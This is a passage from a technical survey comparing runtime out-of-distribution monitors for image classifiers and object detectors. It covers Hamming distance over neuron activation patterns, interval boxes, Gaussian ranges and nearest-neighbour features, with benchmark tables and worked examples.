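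They ran 308 such experiments for each method, using the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The paper names seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces), and four collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet). These allow only 210 ordered combinations of three, so the count must include the two kinds of random noise that the slides also list. The total is exactly 308 if six of the nine sets serve as training data and no experiment pairs CIFAR-10 with STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes.

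According to the slides, there are 17 rival detectors. The simplest sets a threshold on softmax confidence. ODIN rescales the softmax scores and slightly alters the input to make unfamiliar images stand out. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the real-valued activations lie from each class's average, accounting for their spread. The table shows AUROCs for VGG-16, averaged over the experiments with each training set. The NAP column is for the version that adds up distances, here over nine layers.

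| Training data | NAP | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 99.99% | 98.08% | 93.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.36% | 98.63% | 88.83% | 74.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% | 82.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.20% | 68.16% | 78.41% | 70.18% |
| STL-10 | 95.20% | 91.04% | 89.13% | 69.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% | 66.96% |
| All experiments | 91.37% | 88.36% | 86.50% | 76.15% |

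NAP has the highest overall average, so on/off bits carry a lot of information about whether an image resembles the training data. Its lead comes from the networks trained on STL-10 and TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-10, eight other methods did better, and the plain softmax threshold was almost as good as NAP.

Olber and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of images that a detector correctly sorts into familiar and OOD. Guessing would give 50%. The voting version of NAP reached 83.26% with VGG-16, which still means sorting about one image in six wrongly, and the best version for ResNet-50 reached 79.82%. On CIFAR-10, the softmax threshold was more accurate than the better NAP version with both networks, at 77.1% against 74.4% for VGG-16 and 78.1% against 76.1% for ResNet-50.

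The margins over the best rival are smaller than they first appear, because the paper states them as relative improvements.

| Network and measure | Best rival | Improvement as reported | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, AUROC | Mahalanobis | 3.4% | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50, AUROC | ODIN | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| VGG-16, accuracy | Mahalanobis | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, accuracy | Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 0.9 |

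NAP also had an advantage in how its settings were chosen. Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations per network, which differed in the number of layers, the way of combining them and the rule for choosing settings. They picked the best ones using results from the same 308 experiments as the comparison, while the rivals ran with published settings. Only two of the 16 configurations were more accurate than the Mahalanobis detector on VGG-16, and seven were on ResNet-50. So the accuracy results support only the claim that NAP is about as good as the best rivals. Its three-point lead in AUROC on VGG-16 is more substantial.

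But much of that lead comes from the TinyImageNet results, where three well-regarded rivals, Energy, ReAct and ASH-B, did no better than chance with VGG-16, scoring between 49.9% and 50.0%. With ResNet-50 and the same training data, they scored between 62.6% and 71.4%. Something about that particular VGG-16 network, or about how these methods ran on it, probably made them fail, so NAP's strong result there may be weak evidence of how it compares on other networks.

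NAP's speed is a clearer advantage. On a graphics card from 2017, NAP took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16 and 15 with ResNet-50. The softmax threshold took 2 and 7 milliseconds, presumably almost all to run the network, so NAP's search adds roughly 6 to 8 milliseconds. ODIN took 10 and 28 milliseconds, and the Mahalanobis detector took 217 and 86. A car that processes ten images per second has 100 milliseconds for each, so NAP is easily fast enough.

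### Object detection with one central pattern per class

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a car or robot usually needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a class. The monitor then has to judge each box separately.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Activation Pattern Monitoring and Uncertainty Characterisation in Image Classification*, built such a monitor for the object detector Faster R-CNN. To avoid storing many patterns, they keep one central pattern for each class, the one with the smallest total Hamming distance to the class's training patterns. They compute it by dynamic programming, but because each bit contributes to the total separately, taking the more common value at each position gives the same result. For example, the central pattern of 110, 100 and 111 is 110.

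They then measure the distances from the central pattern to training patterns of the same class and to those of other classes. To see how well the class stands apart, they divide the range of distances into equal intervals and compare the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(α‖β) = Σⱼ αⱼ log(αⱼ/βⱼ)

αⱼ is the share of same-class patterns in interval *j*, and βⱼ is the share of other-class patterns. If 80% of the same-class patterns and 10% of the others fall into the nearer of two intervals, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

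The divergence describes how separable the classes are, but the monitor's decision depends only on the Hamming distance. Wang and colleagues trust a prediction if its pattern is closer to the central pattern than any training pattern from another class. They reject it if its pattern is farther from the central pattern than the closest 5% of those other-class patterns. They send predictions that fall in between to a person.

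In their test on MNIST, 62.62% of the digits counted as handled correctly without help, 36.73% went to a person, and the monitor misjudged 0.65%. The network appears to be the one Cheng and colleagues used, since it has the same 40 monitored neurons and the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that it got 9,881 test digits right and 119 wrong, which matches the counts inferred above from the 2018 percentages.

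They report over 99% accuracy, but that counts every digit sent to a person as a success. If the misjudged 0.65% were all wrong answers that the monitor trusted, 65 of the 119 errors got through, and people would have examined 3,673 digits to stop at most 54 errors. Exact matching in the 2018 experiment caught 82 errors with 766 alarms. A single central pattern evidently loses a lot of detail, and it would represent a class poorly if the class contained several distinct groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

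The Faster R-CNN experiment used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. The monitor handled 55.69% of the test cases correctly, sent 38.99% to a person and misjudged 5.32%. Only 28% of the detector's boxes in the test set were correct, so the 55.69% must include boxes that the monitor rightly rejected, unless it covers a different selection of boxes.

### Object detection with many patterns per class

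Two years later, Olber, Radlak and colleagues, who invented NAP, adapted it to object detectors in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (2023). They call the result NAPTRON. They run the detector on the training images and keep only boxes that have the right class and overlap sufficiently with a real object. For each of these, they store the activation pattern from one layer of the part of the network that assigns classes. A new box's score is the distance from its activation pattern to the nearest stored pattern for its predicted class.

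In Faster R-CNN, that part of the network processes each box separately, so every box has its own pattern. RetinaNet and FCOS, which were also tested, use convolutional layers there. For these two, NAPTRON reads one value per channel at the grid position of the box's centre, so boxes centred on the same position share a pattern. NAPTRON therefore does not need NAP's pooling, and NAP's percentile cut-off did not help either. With Faster R-CNN, a cut-off of zero gave an AUROC of 77.1%, while setting the lowest 90% of values to 0 reduced it to 75.0%.

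Olber and colleagues also replaced the nearest-pattern distance with the average distance to all stored patterns. In the best layer this made little difference (77.3% instead of 77.1%), but in the features that feed into that part of the network, the AUROC rose from 71.0% to 76.6%. This is a surprising result for a method built on nearest neighbours. The average distance doesn't even require a stored set, because it equals

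Σⱼ |vⱼ − fⱼ|

where vⱼ is bit *j* of the new pattern and fⱼ is the share of stored patterns in which that bit is 1. For the stored patterns 110010 and 010011, the shares are 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. The new pattern 110110 is at an average distance of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, the mean of its distances 1 and 3. One number per neuron thus did as well as the full collection of patterns in these tests, or better. Like Wang and colleagues' central pattern it summarises each class, but it keeps how often each neuron was on rather than only the majority.

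The main comparison tested detectors in two settings. In the first, they were trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and tested on COCO, whose 80 classes include those 20. In the second, they were trained on four classes from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, and tested on all ten. Olber and colleagues report the AUROC and the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. By the usual convention, this false-positive rate is the share of unknown objects that a monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, so lower is better.

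| Data | Detector | Unknown objects accepted: NAPTRON | Unknown objects accepted: best rival | AUROC: NAPTRON | AUROC: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC to COCO | Faster R-CNN | 56.8% | 65.5% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| | RetinaNet | 60.6% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| | FCOS | 59.8% | 69.9% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 76.0% | 78.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| | RetinaNet | 87.4% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 60.4% |
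| | FCOS | 77.9% | 83.0% | 69.8% | 70.7% |

NAPTRON accepted the fewest unknown objects in all six cases and had the best AUROC in three. A method called VOS had a higher AUROC in both cases that used Faster R-CNN, but it requires special training of the detector, whereas NAPTRON leaves the detector unchanged. Olber and colleagues found that such changes usually make a detector worse at ordinary object detection.

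At this threshold, NAPTRON still missed more than half of the unknown objects in its best case. In the driving scenes, which are closest to the method's intended use, it missed between 76% and 87%.

NAPTRON's results don't support the reasoning behind it, which was that training produces relatively few patterns, so an unseen one would reliably indicate OOD data. In a plot for bottles in Faster R-CNN, the nearest training pattern is roughly 175 to 325 bits away for both correctly recognised bottles and unknown objects, so practically every detection has an unseen pattern. Known and unknown objects differ instead in how far away the nearest pattern is, though the distances for the two groups overlap in the plot.

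NAPTRON can only score boxes that the detector draws. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for laser-scan object detectors, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate box at all. It cites earlier work on camera images in which pruning, binarising and scaling activation patterns helped to reveal missed objects. Binary patterns are thus still used, but as input to a monitor that looks for missing boxes instead of scoring existing ones.

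### Detectors that moved away from the nearest pattern

Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced a method in 2026 that uses Hamming distance only to sort the training images of each class into groups with similar activation patterns. For each group, they record the lowest and highest real value of every monitored quantity. They then count how many of a new input's values fall outside each group's ranges, and the lowest count is the input's score. Like a Hamming distance, this score counts mismatches, but a mismatch is a value outside the range seen in training rather than a flipped bit.

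They use Hamming distance for grouping only in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, they record the fraction of positions at which each channel is on, then sum the absolute differences between two inputs' fractions. If every fraction were 0 or 1, this sum would equal the Hamming distance. NAP can assign a 1 both to a channel that responds in one spot and to one that responds across the whole image, but their fractions differ.

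In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tried Hamming distances for a monitor built into a chip, then abandoned them. Their monitor computes eight summary values for each input, such as the average brightness and the largest activation in one layer. An early design encoded these values as 24 bits and accepted an input if its code lay within a fixed Hamming radius of any of five reference codes. The radius had to be at least 10 to avoid rejecting too many ordinary inputs, but at 10 a single reference code already accepts 27.1% of all possible codes.

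This result is a reason for caution about short codes and few references, but it doesn't test NAP, which uses hundreds of bits and thousands of stored patterns. A second finding is more relevant to NAP because it concerns any score that adds up differences. When Sateesan and Dushku severely reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, checking only the spread of the pixel values detected 82.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A summed Hamming distance detected 0.1%, because one large deviation had little effect on a sum of many ordinary values. Their final design checks each of the eight values against its own range.

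They also show why a good AUROC can be misleading. One of their eight values, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the classes, separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 83.6%, but detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. NAP's AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 is almost the same (83.6% with VGG-16), and Olber and colleagues do not report how many OOD images it detects at such a low false-alarm rate.

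## The rival view: on/off bits discard too much

Suppose a neuron's value lies between 0.1 and 2 on every training image, and a new input raises it to 50. The neuron is on in every case, so its bit is always 1 and a Hamming-distance check misses the change. A monitor that had recorded the training range would raise an alarm. Critics of on/off bits have built several monitors that store each neuron's range, its average and spread, or all its training values.

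### Boxes in place of patterns

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) kept the 2018 monitor's plan but stored ranges instead of bits. They ran the training images through the finished network and collected the monitored layer's values for each class, using only images that the network classified correctly. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort each class's images into clusters with similar values. Because k-means needs the number of clusters in advance, they increased that number until adding another cluster barely tightened the grouping.

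For each cluster, the monitor records every neuron's lowest and highest value. These ranges form a rectangle when there are two neurons, or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more, which Henzinger and colleagues call a box. The monitor accepts a decision if the new input's values lie inside at least one box of the predicted class.

Their paper works through a layer of two neurons with one cluster per class. The last column below adds the activation patterns for comparison.

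| Class | Values on the training inputs | Box | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30–0.52 and 0.45–0.51 | 11 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0–0.04 and 0.27–0.39 | 11, 01 |

The boxes lie well apart, but the pattern 11 occurs in both classes. If the network assigns an input with the values (0.45, 0.48) to class B, the box monitor raises an alarm, but a Hamming-distance monitor accepts the decision even at a radius of 0.

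Boxes keep the one-sided guarantee of the 2018 monitor. They also work with any activation function, whereas a cut-off at zero suits ReLU. The storage they need doesn't depend on the amount of training data, because they keep only two numbers per neuron for each cluster.

### How boxes compared with Boolean patterns

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on all the classes, so the withheld ones served as unfamiliar inputs. They compared boxes with softmax thresholds and, where they could, with the 2018 monitor.

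For MNIST, they report 8 seconds to build the boxes and 48 seconds to build the Boolean monitor. The 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took 159 seconds according to their table of run times, so the boxes took longer to build. Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. Much of that gap probably comes from how they implemented the Boolean monitor, because BDD lookups take very few steps.

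On their second network, which has 84 neurons in the monitored layer, the Boolean monitor ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop. The rule of thumb that a BDD can handle about 200 neurons is evidently too optimistic for some data. The memory problem comes from the BDD rather than from the use of on/off bits, since NAP compares much longer patterns without building a diagram.

The paper shows the detection rates only as bars in a chart, without the numbers, so it documents the overhead of the two monitors better than any difference in detection. When the researchers added test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes, the false alarms on those images disappeared and detection barely changed. The false alarms were certain to disappear, because a box monitor accepts every correctly classified image it was built from.

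An engineer can enlarge the boxes, just as they can widen a Hamming radius. For MNIST with five known classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms. They determined this figure from the test images, so it may not hold for the different images a car would encounter. For the traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they enlarged the boxes by 10% and used a coarser clustering.

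### An example in favour of patterns

A box records each neuron's range separately, so it doesn't record which values occurred together. Suppose two neurons had the values (1, 0) on one training image and (0, 1) on another. A single box around both points runs from 0 to 1 for each neuron, so it accepts (0.9, 0.9), although the two neurons were never on at the same time. An on/off monitor stores the patterns 10 and 01, so with a radius of 0 it rejects the new pattern, 11. With a radius of 1 it accepts 11, because 11 differs from each stored pattern in only one bit.

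| Monitor | Values (0.9, 0.9) | Values (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, radius 0 | alarm | accepts |
| Patterns, radius 1 | accepts | accepts |
| One box | accepts | alarm |
| Two boxes, one per cluster | alarm | alarm |

Clustering solves the problem here by giving each training image its own box. But a real cluster holds many images, so its box again covers combinations that none of them produced.

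Henzinger and colleagues also tried shapes that record how pairs of neurons behave together. An "octagon" limits each value and the sum and difference of every pair. Both training images above have a sum of 1, so an octagon rejects (0.9, 0.9), whose sum is 1.8. But the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. On MNIST, octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took 2 seconds. The boxes also detected more and raised fewer false alarms, so monitoring more layers was a better use of computing time than drawing tighter shapes.

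### Typical values instead of extremes

A single odd training image can stretch a box. If 99 images give a neuron the value 1 and one image gives it 50, the range runs from 1 to 50 and the monitor accepts any value in between for that neuron.

In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues proposed fitting a bell curve to a neuron's training values instead (*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*). The monitor checks whether a new value is typical, for example within two standard deviations of the mean. In the example above, the mean is 1.49 and the standard deviation about 4.9, so the upper limit falls from 50 to about 11.

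Unlike boxes, ranges based on a bell curve don't guarantee that every training input is accepted. Even if the curve fits, only about 95.4% of a neuron's values lie within two standard deviations. For 40 independent neurons, the chance that every value falls in that range is only about 15%, so a monitor that raised an alarm at a single outlier would do so for most ordinary decisions. The monitor has to tolerate some outliers, and someone has to choose how many, just as someone has to choose a Hamming radius.

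Hashemi and colleagues report that their method performs better than earlier interval monitors. But it treats each neuron separately, so it would accept (0.9, 0.9) in the example above, where each neuron has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later combined the box monitor's clusters with the Gaussian monitor's typical values. The clusters restore some of the information about which values occur together.

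A range or a bell curve can't represent a gap in a neuron's training values. If those values all lie near 0.1 or near 2, both methods accept a value of 1. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by estimating how often the training data put each neuron in its current state, and it treats rare states as signs of OOD data. It defines a neuron's state by both the neuron's value and its influence on the network's decision.

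### Distance to the nearest real-valued vectors

The real-valued method closest to NAP also searches for nearest neighbours, but it compares the activation values themselves instead of on/off bits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store a feature vector, the list of values in the last layer before the output, for every training image. They divide each vector **h** by its length, so that **z** = **h**/‖**h**‖, and score a new input by the Euclidean distance from its **z** to the *k*-th nearest stored **z**. For CIFAR-10 they use *k* = 50, so a single unusual training image can't make an unusual input look similar to the training data.

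This method assumes no particular distribution of the features. Sun and colleagues tested whether each class's feature vectors follow a multivariate bell curve, as the Mahalanobis detector assumes, and found that they did not. They also set their threshold without examples of OOD data, by choosing the distance that accepts, say, 95% of in-distribution images. NAP uses OOD examples to set its radii.

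They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on five collections of OOD images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, their detector also accepted 29.2% of the OOD images, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis detector and 57.7% for a softmax threshold. Its average AUROC was 94.6%, compared with 86.5% for Mahalanobis and 90.9% for softmax. The results varied between kinds of OOD data more widely than the averages show. The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC on house numbers (97.8% against 95.5%) but a far lower one on photographs of places (69.6% against 89.9%).

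Sun and colleagues found that the distance performs poorly on the raw features of an ordinary classifier. Dividing by the length was essential, but it discards overall scale, which is also part of what bits discard. In the earlier counterexample, multiplying a training image by 1,000 makes every feature 1,000 times as large but leaves **z** unchanged. This detector therefore gives the new input the same score as the original image, even though it works with real values.

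Normalised vectors keep the proportions between neurons' values. The activations (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have the on/off pattern 11, so their Hamming distance is 0, but their normalised vectors are 1.27 apart. The largest possible distance between two such vectors after ReLU is about 1.41.

### Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring

Box monitors and the 2018 monitor both output only yes or no. *Into the Unknown* (2020), from the group that invented box monitors, criticizes both kinds as "purely qualitative" and therefore unable to adapt. Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which Yahiaoui and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses boxes to produce a graded score, with Hamming distance in a supporting role.

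That role follows from how a ReLU network divides up its inputs. BBAS records the sums before ReLU, so a neuron's range can cross zero. If the ranges of *n* neurons do, the box covers up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, including combinations that no training image produced. Suppose a cluster contains only the patterns 110010 and 110110. They differ in one position, so only one neuron's range crosses zero and the box covers no other pattern. A cluster of 110010 and 010011 has two such neurons, and its box also covers the unseen patterns 110011 and 010010. Grouping training images by Hamming distance therefore keeps unseen combinations out of the boxes.

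Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster with complete linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members and so avoids long, straggling clusters. As a second reason for using Hamming distance, they prove that flipping one bit changes the network's affine function only in a limited way.

They cluster by Hamming distance in only one example, a small network with two input values. They group its training data into 30 clusters and draw the regions that the boxes accept, but they don't measure detection. They clustered in other ways for all the networks in their benchmarks, so the benchmark results are evidence for boxes but provide little evidence about Hamming distance.

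#### From boxes to a score

For convolutional networks, BBAS describes each channel by the fraction of positions at which it is on, its lowest value and its highest value. It also uses the features from the last layer before the output. It divides these features by their overall length, as Sun and colleagues do. It does the same with the lowest and highest values, but not with the fractions, which already lie between 0 and 1.

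BBAS can score an input by how many of its values lie outside a box's ranges or by the total distance they lie outside them. Suppose a box has the ranges 0 to 1, 0.2 to 0.5 and −1 to 0.3, and a new input has the values 1.5, 0.4 and −3. The first value lies outside its range by 0.5 and the third by 2, so the count is 2 and the total distance is 2.5.

A graded score is needed because even an ordinary image will usually have some values outside its cluster's box. BBAS divides each class into about as many clusters as the square root of the number of images in the class, which for CIFAR-10 gives 70 clusters of about 71 images each. If a new image resembles the images in a cluster, its value for any one neuron has a 2 in 72 chance of being a new minimum or maximum. With 512 neurons, about 14 values will lie outside the box on average. A monitor that required a perfect fit would reject nearly every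 ordinary image, unless another box happened to fit much better.

A weighted version calculates the score for every class instead of only the predicted one, multiplies each by the network's softmax probability for that class, and adds the results. If two classes have probabilities of 70% and 30% and scores of 2 and 10, the weighted score is 4.4. This helps when the network splits its probability between classes, but it also makes the score depend on softmax confidence.

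#### Benchmark results

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS with OpenOOD, a benchmark that supplies trained networks and fixed sets of near-OOD and far-OOD images. The table shows average AUROCs for ResNets. Both BBAS columns use the count of values outside the box. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a version with 200.

| Training data | OOD data | Softmax threshold | Mahalanobis | *k* nearest vectors | BBAS | Weighted BBAS |
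|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 69.4% | 82.4% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 74.7% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2% | 74.3% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 84.2% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 58.7% | 80.2% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 61.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
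| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0% | 55.4% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 78.6% |

On far-OOD images, BBAS clearly beats a softmax threshold everywhere, and it beats the nearest-vector method by almost six points on CIFAR-100. SCALE, which adjusts the activations before computing confidence, did even better on ImageNet-1K, scoring 96.5% on far-OOD images and 81.4% on near-OOD images.

Keeping real values helps much less on near-OOD images. The unweighted BBAS score was worse than the softmax threshold in three of the four cases, and the weighted score was at most 2.7 points better. The gap should be wider if real values held much information about these images that the softmax scores lack.

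BBAS also did well with two transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. With weighting, it reached near-OOD AUROCs of 82.3% and 83.0% on ImageNet-1K, while the best rivals in the main comparison reached 80.1% and 79.0%. For these networks, BBAS drew its boxes around the last block's output and used no on/off information.

The method also takes little compute. For CIFAR-100, building the boxes took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network. In the test, running the network took 4 seconds and scoring took 0.8.

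### Does on/off information lose much?

Yahiaoui and colleagues built boxes from one kind of value at a time to find out which information matters. The fraction of positions at which a channel is on, like an on/off bit, ignores how strongly the channel responds, but it can take values between 0 and 1. The table shows AUROCs for the unweighted score.

| Values in the boxes | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
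|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features before the output | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| Lowest value per channel | 94.27% | 90.54% | 86.44% | 77.92% |
| Highest value per channel | 93.29% | 89.72% | 87.50% | 75.83% |
| Fraction of positions on | 95.83% | 90.15% | 87.18% | 72.06% |
| All combined | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

For CIFAR-10 and far-OOD images, the fraction alone performed best, 3.3 points ahead of the real-valued features and also ahead of all values combined. It performed worst for CIFAR-100 and near-OOD images, 7.6 points behind the features. Repeated runs varied by well under one point in both cases, so chance doesn't explain either gap.

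Part of the gap, however, arises because the features come from the last layer before the output, while the fractions come from earlier, convolutional layers. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added more convolutional layers to the combined boxes, far-OOD detection improved on both datasets, but near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.6% to 76.2%. Comparing the fractions with the lowest and highest values is fairer, because they come from the same layers. The fractions still lead by 1.6 to 2.5 points on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and trail by 3.8 to 5.9 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

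On/off information thus seems enough to recognise an image that hardly resembles the training data, but knowing how strongly the network responded helps to separate similar objects when there are many classes. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of single bits, which hold less information than a fraction.

How the images were clustered mattered less. Clustering them by the fractions instead of the features raised far-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 from 86.7% to 88.0%, but lowered near-OOD detection from 78.8% to 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the differences were at most 0.4 points. In a fully connected network, Hamming distance would replace the comparison of fractions, so these small differences give no reason to expect clustering by Hamming distance to help much.

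### The reply for bits

The obvious argument for bits is that they take little memory. This argument is strong against the nearest-vector method but weaker against boxes. With 70 clusters in each of ten classes, BBAS stores 1,400 limits per monitored value, or 44,800 bits. That is slightly less than the 50,000 bits per neuron needed to store the patterns of 50,000 training images.

A better argument is that a stored pattern records which neurons were on together. Boxes lose this information unless the clusters are small, and Gaussian intervals lose it entirely when they treat each neuron separately. But using a Hamming radius above 0 also loses some of it, as the example with (0.9, 0.9) shows, and practical monitors need such a radius to avoid constant false alarms.

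Bits also ignore scale. If a brighter image raises a neuron's activation from 2 to 2.1, a strict box triggers an alarm, but the bit stays the same. Sun and colleagues and Yahiaoui and colleagues all improve their detectors by removing overall scale. This only partly supports the case for bits, because a bit also removes the proportions between neurons, and the near-OOD results for CIFAR-100 suggest that magnitudes carry useful information.

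Some monitors combine the two approaches. Cheng describes one that uses several bits per neuron to record which interval the neuron's value lies in. The 2023 tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes another, which selects neurons that are always on or always off for a class and gives each an upper or lower limit, chosen to exclude values from misclassified training images. It then counts the neurons whose values violate their limits, as a Hamming distance counts bits that differ.

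A direct test would compare detectors that use bits, boxes and real-valued vectors on the same networks and the same OOD images. Olber and colleagues showed that bits can outperform the Mahalanobis detector, but BBAS and the nearest-vector method also outperform that detector, often by much more. Yahiaoui and colleagues list 22 other detectors in their full results, and none of them compares activation patterns by Hamming distance.

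## Does a small Hamming distance mean that two inputs are alike?

A Hamming-distance check is useful only if similar bit strings come from inputs that are alike in a way that matters for the decision. This depends on whether engineers read the bits straight from the input or, as in the monitors described so far, from the network's neurons.

### Bits read straight from the input

The simplest check would compare the inputs directly, without using the network. Suppose a scanner stores each pixel of a handwritten digit as one bit, 1 for ink and 0 for paper, and a "1" is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long. Shifting the stroke 2 pixels to the right removes ink from 40 pixels and adds it to 40 others, so the Hamming distance is 80. Adding a 12-pixel bar at the top turns the "1" into a "7" but changes only 12 bits. With a radius of 20 around the original "1", the check would accept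 the "7" as familiar but flag the shifted "1". The distance also doesn't show how far the stroke moved, because a 10-pixel shift changes 80 bits too.

The Hamming distance between two numbers also depends on how the computer encodes them. Brightness usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and takes up eight bits. In plain binary, the levels 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits, although hardly anyone could see the difference. Raising every value in a uniformly grey image of CIFAR-10 size from 127 to 128 therefore flips all 24,576 bits.

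In standard binary, consecutive numbers can differ in several bits. Gray code arranges the bit strings so that consecutive numbers always differ in exactly one bit, but numbers that are far apart can differ in one bit too.

| Brightness levels | Plain binary | Distance | Gray code | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 and 128 | 01111111, 10000000 | 8 | 01000000, 11000000 | 1 |
| 0 and 128 | 00000000, 10000000 | 1 | 00000000, 11000000 | 2 |
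| 0 and 255 | 00000000, 11111111 | 8 | 00000000, 10000000 | 1 |

In 8-bit Gray code, black (0) and white (255) differ by only one bit, as do 127 and 128. A thermometer code, which writes level *n* as *n* ones followed by zeros, makes the Hamming distance equal to the difference in brightness. However, it needs 255 bits per value instead of eight, and shifting a stroke can still produce a large distance between two images that look alike.

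Categories also need an encoding, commonly one-hot, which uses one bit for each possible value. Red might be 100, green 010 and blue 001. Changing red to green then flips two bits, while changing a yes/no field stored as a single bit flips only one, so the encoding alone makes the colour change count twice as much. Counting the fields that differ, instead of the bits, gives both changes equal weight.

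Input bits carry meaning when each one records a separate fact. For a control panel with 30 switches, the Hamming distance between two states is the number of switches whose positions differ, and a distance of at least 1 from every recorded state means that the combination is not in the records. The same applies to categorical records, such as a form with tick boxes. But the Hamming distance counts all bits equally, so a distance of 1 could mean that somebody switched on a reading lamp or closed a safety valve.

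### Monitoring how near inputs are to one another

Some monitors compare inputs directly, but they tend to use distances other than Hamming distance. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that raises an alarm when a classifier gives different answers to two similar inputs. Clemont compares each new input with earlier inputs received in operation, not with the training data. An input unlike any earlier one therefore causes no alarm, whereas a Hamming-distance monitor raises an alarm when an input appears unlike the training data.

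Gupta and colleagues measure closeness by the largest difference in any single feature or by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, depending on the task. One version of the tool uses binary decision diagrams, as the 2018 activation monitor does, but it doesn't count bits. If the permitted difference in age is one year, it sorts ages into one-year intervals, labelling 34.2 as 34 and 35.1 as 35. One diagram stores the combinations of labels that have occurred. A second stores the rule that two combinations are neighbours if every label is the same or adjacent. In plain binary, the ages 63 and 64 differ in all seven bits, but the rule still makes them neighbours. Ages with adjacent labels can differ by almost two years, as 34.1 and 35.9 do, so the tool then compares the real values of the few remaining candidates.

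Even similar inputs can get different answers. In one experiment on COMPAS, a set of about 6,200 criminal-justice records, the monitor found violations on 55.4% of the records for an ordinary network. A violation means that a similar earlier record had received a different answer. A version of the network trained to be fair still had violations on 40.6%. For another pair of networks on the same data, the figures were 1.8% and 0.2%. How often similar inputs get the same answer therefore depends heavily on the network.

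For images, Gupta and colleagues also wanted to detect similar content rather than similar pixels. They used a separate network, DINOv2, to convert each image into 384 numbers, then compared those numbers. In most of these tests, violations became rarer as the researchers corrupted the images more severely. They suspect that badly corrupted images no longer counted as similar to the originals under this distance measure, so the monitor no longer treated a different answer as a violation.

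Activation patterns are also a way to compare images using a network's internal numbers. Yahiaoui and colleagues observe that pixel distance is often a poor guide to whether two images contain the same kind of object, and that many detectors use late layers for this reason. In their account, early layers mostly preserve distances between the raw inputs, while late layers bring together inputs that the network treats alike.

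### What an identical pattern guarantees

The guarantee is strongest when the pattern covers every neuron in every hidden layer of a ReLU network. Each neuron in the first layer is on when a weighted sum of the input values exceeds a threshold, so the boundary between its two states is flat (a straight line if there are two input values). Once the first layer's bits are fixed, each sum in the second layer is also an affine function of the input, so each second-layer bit shows which side of another flat boundary the input is on. The same is true of each later layer once the bits of all earlier layers are fixed.

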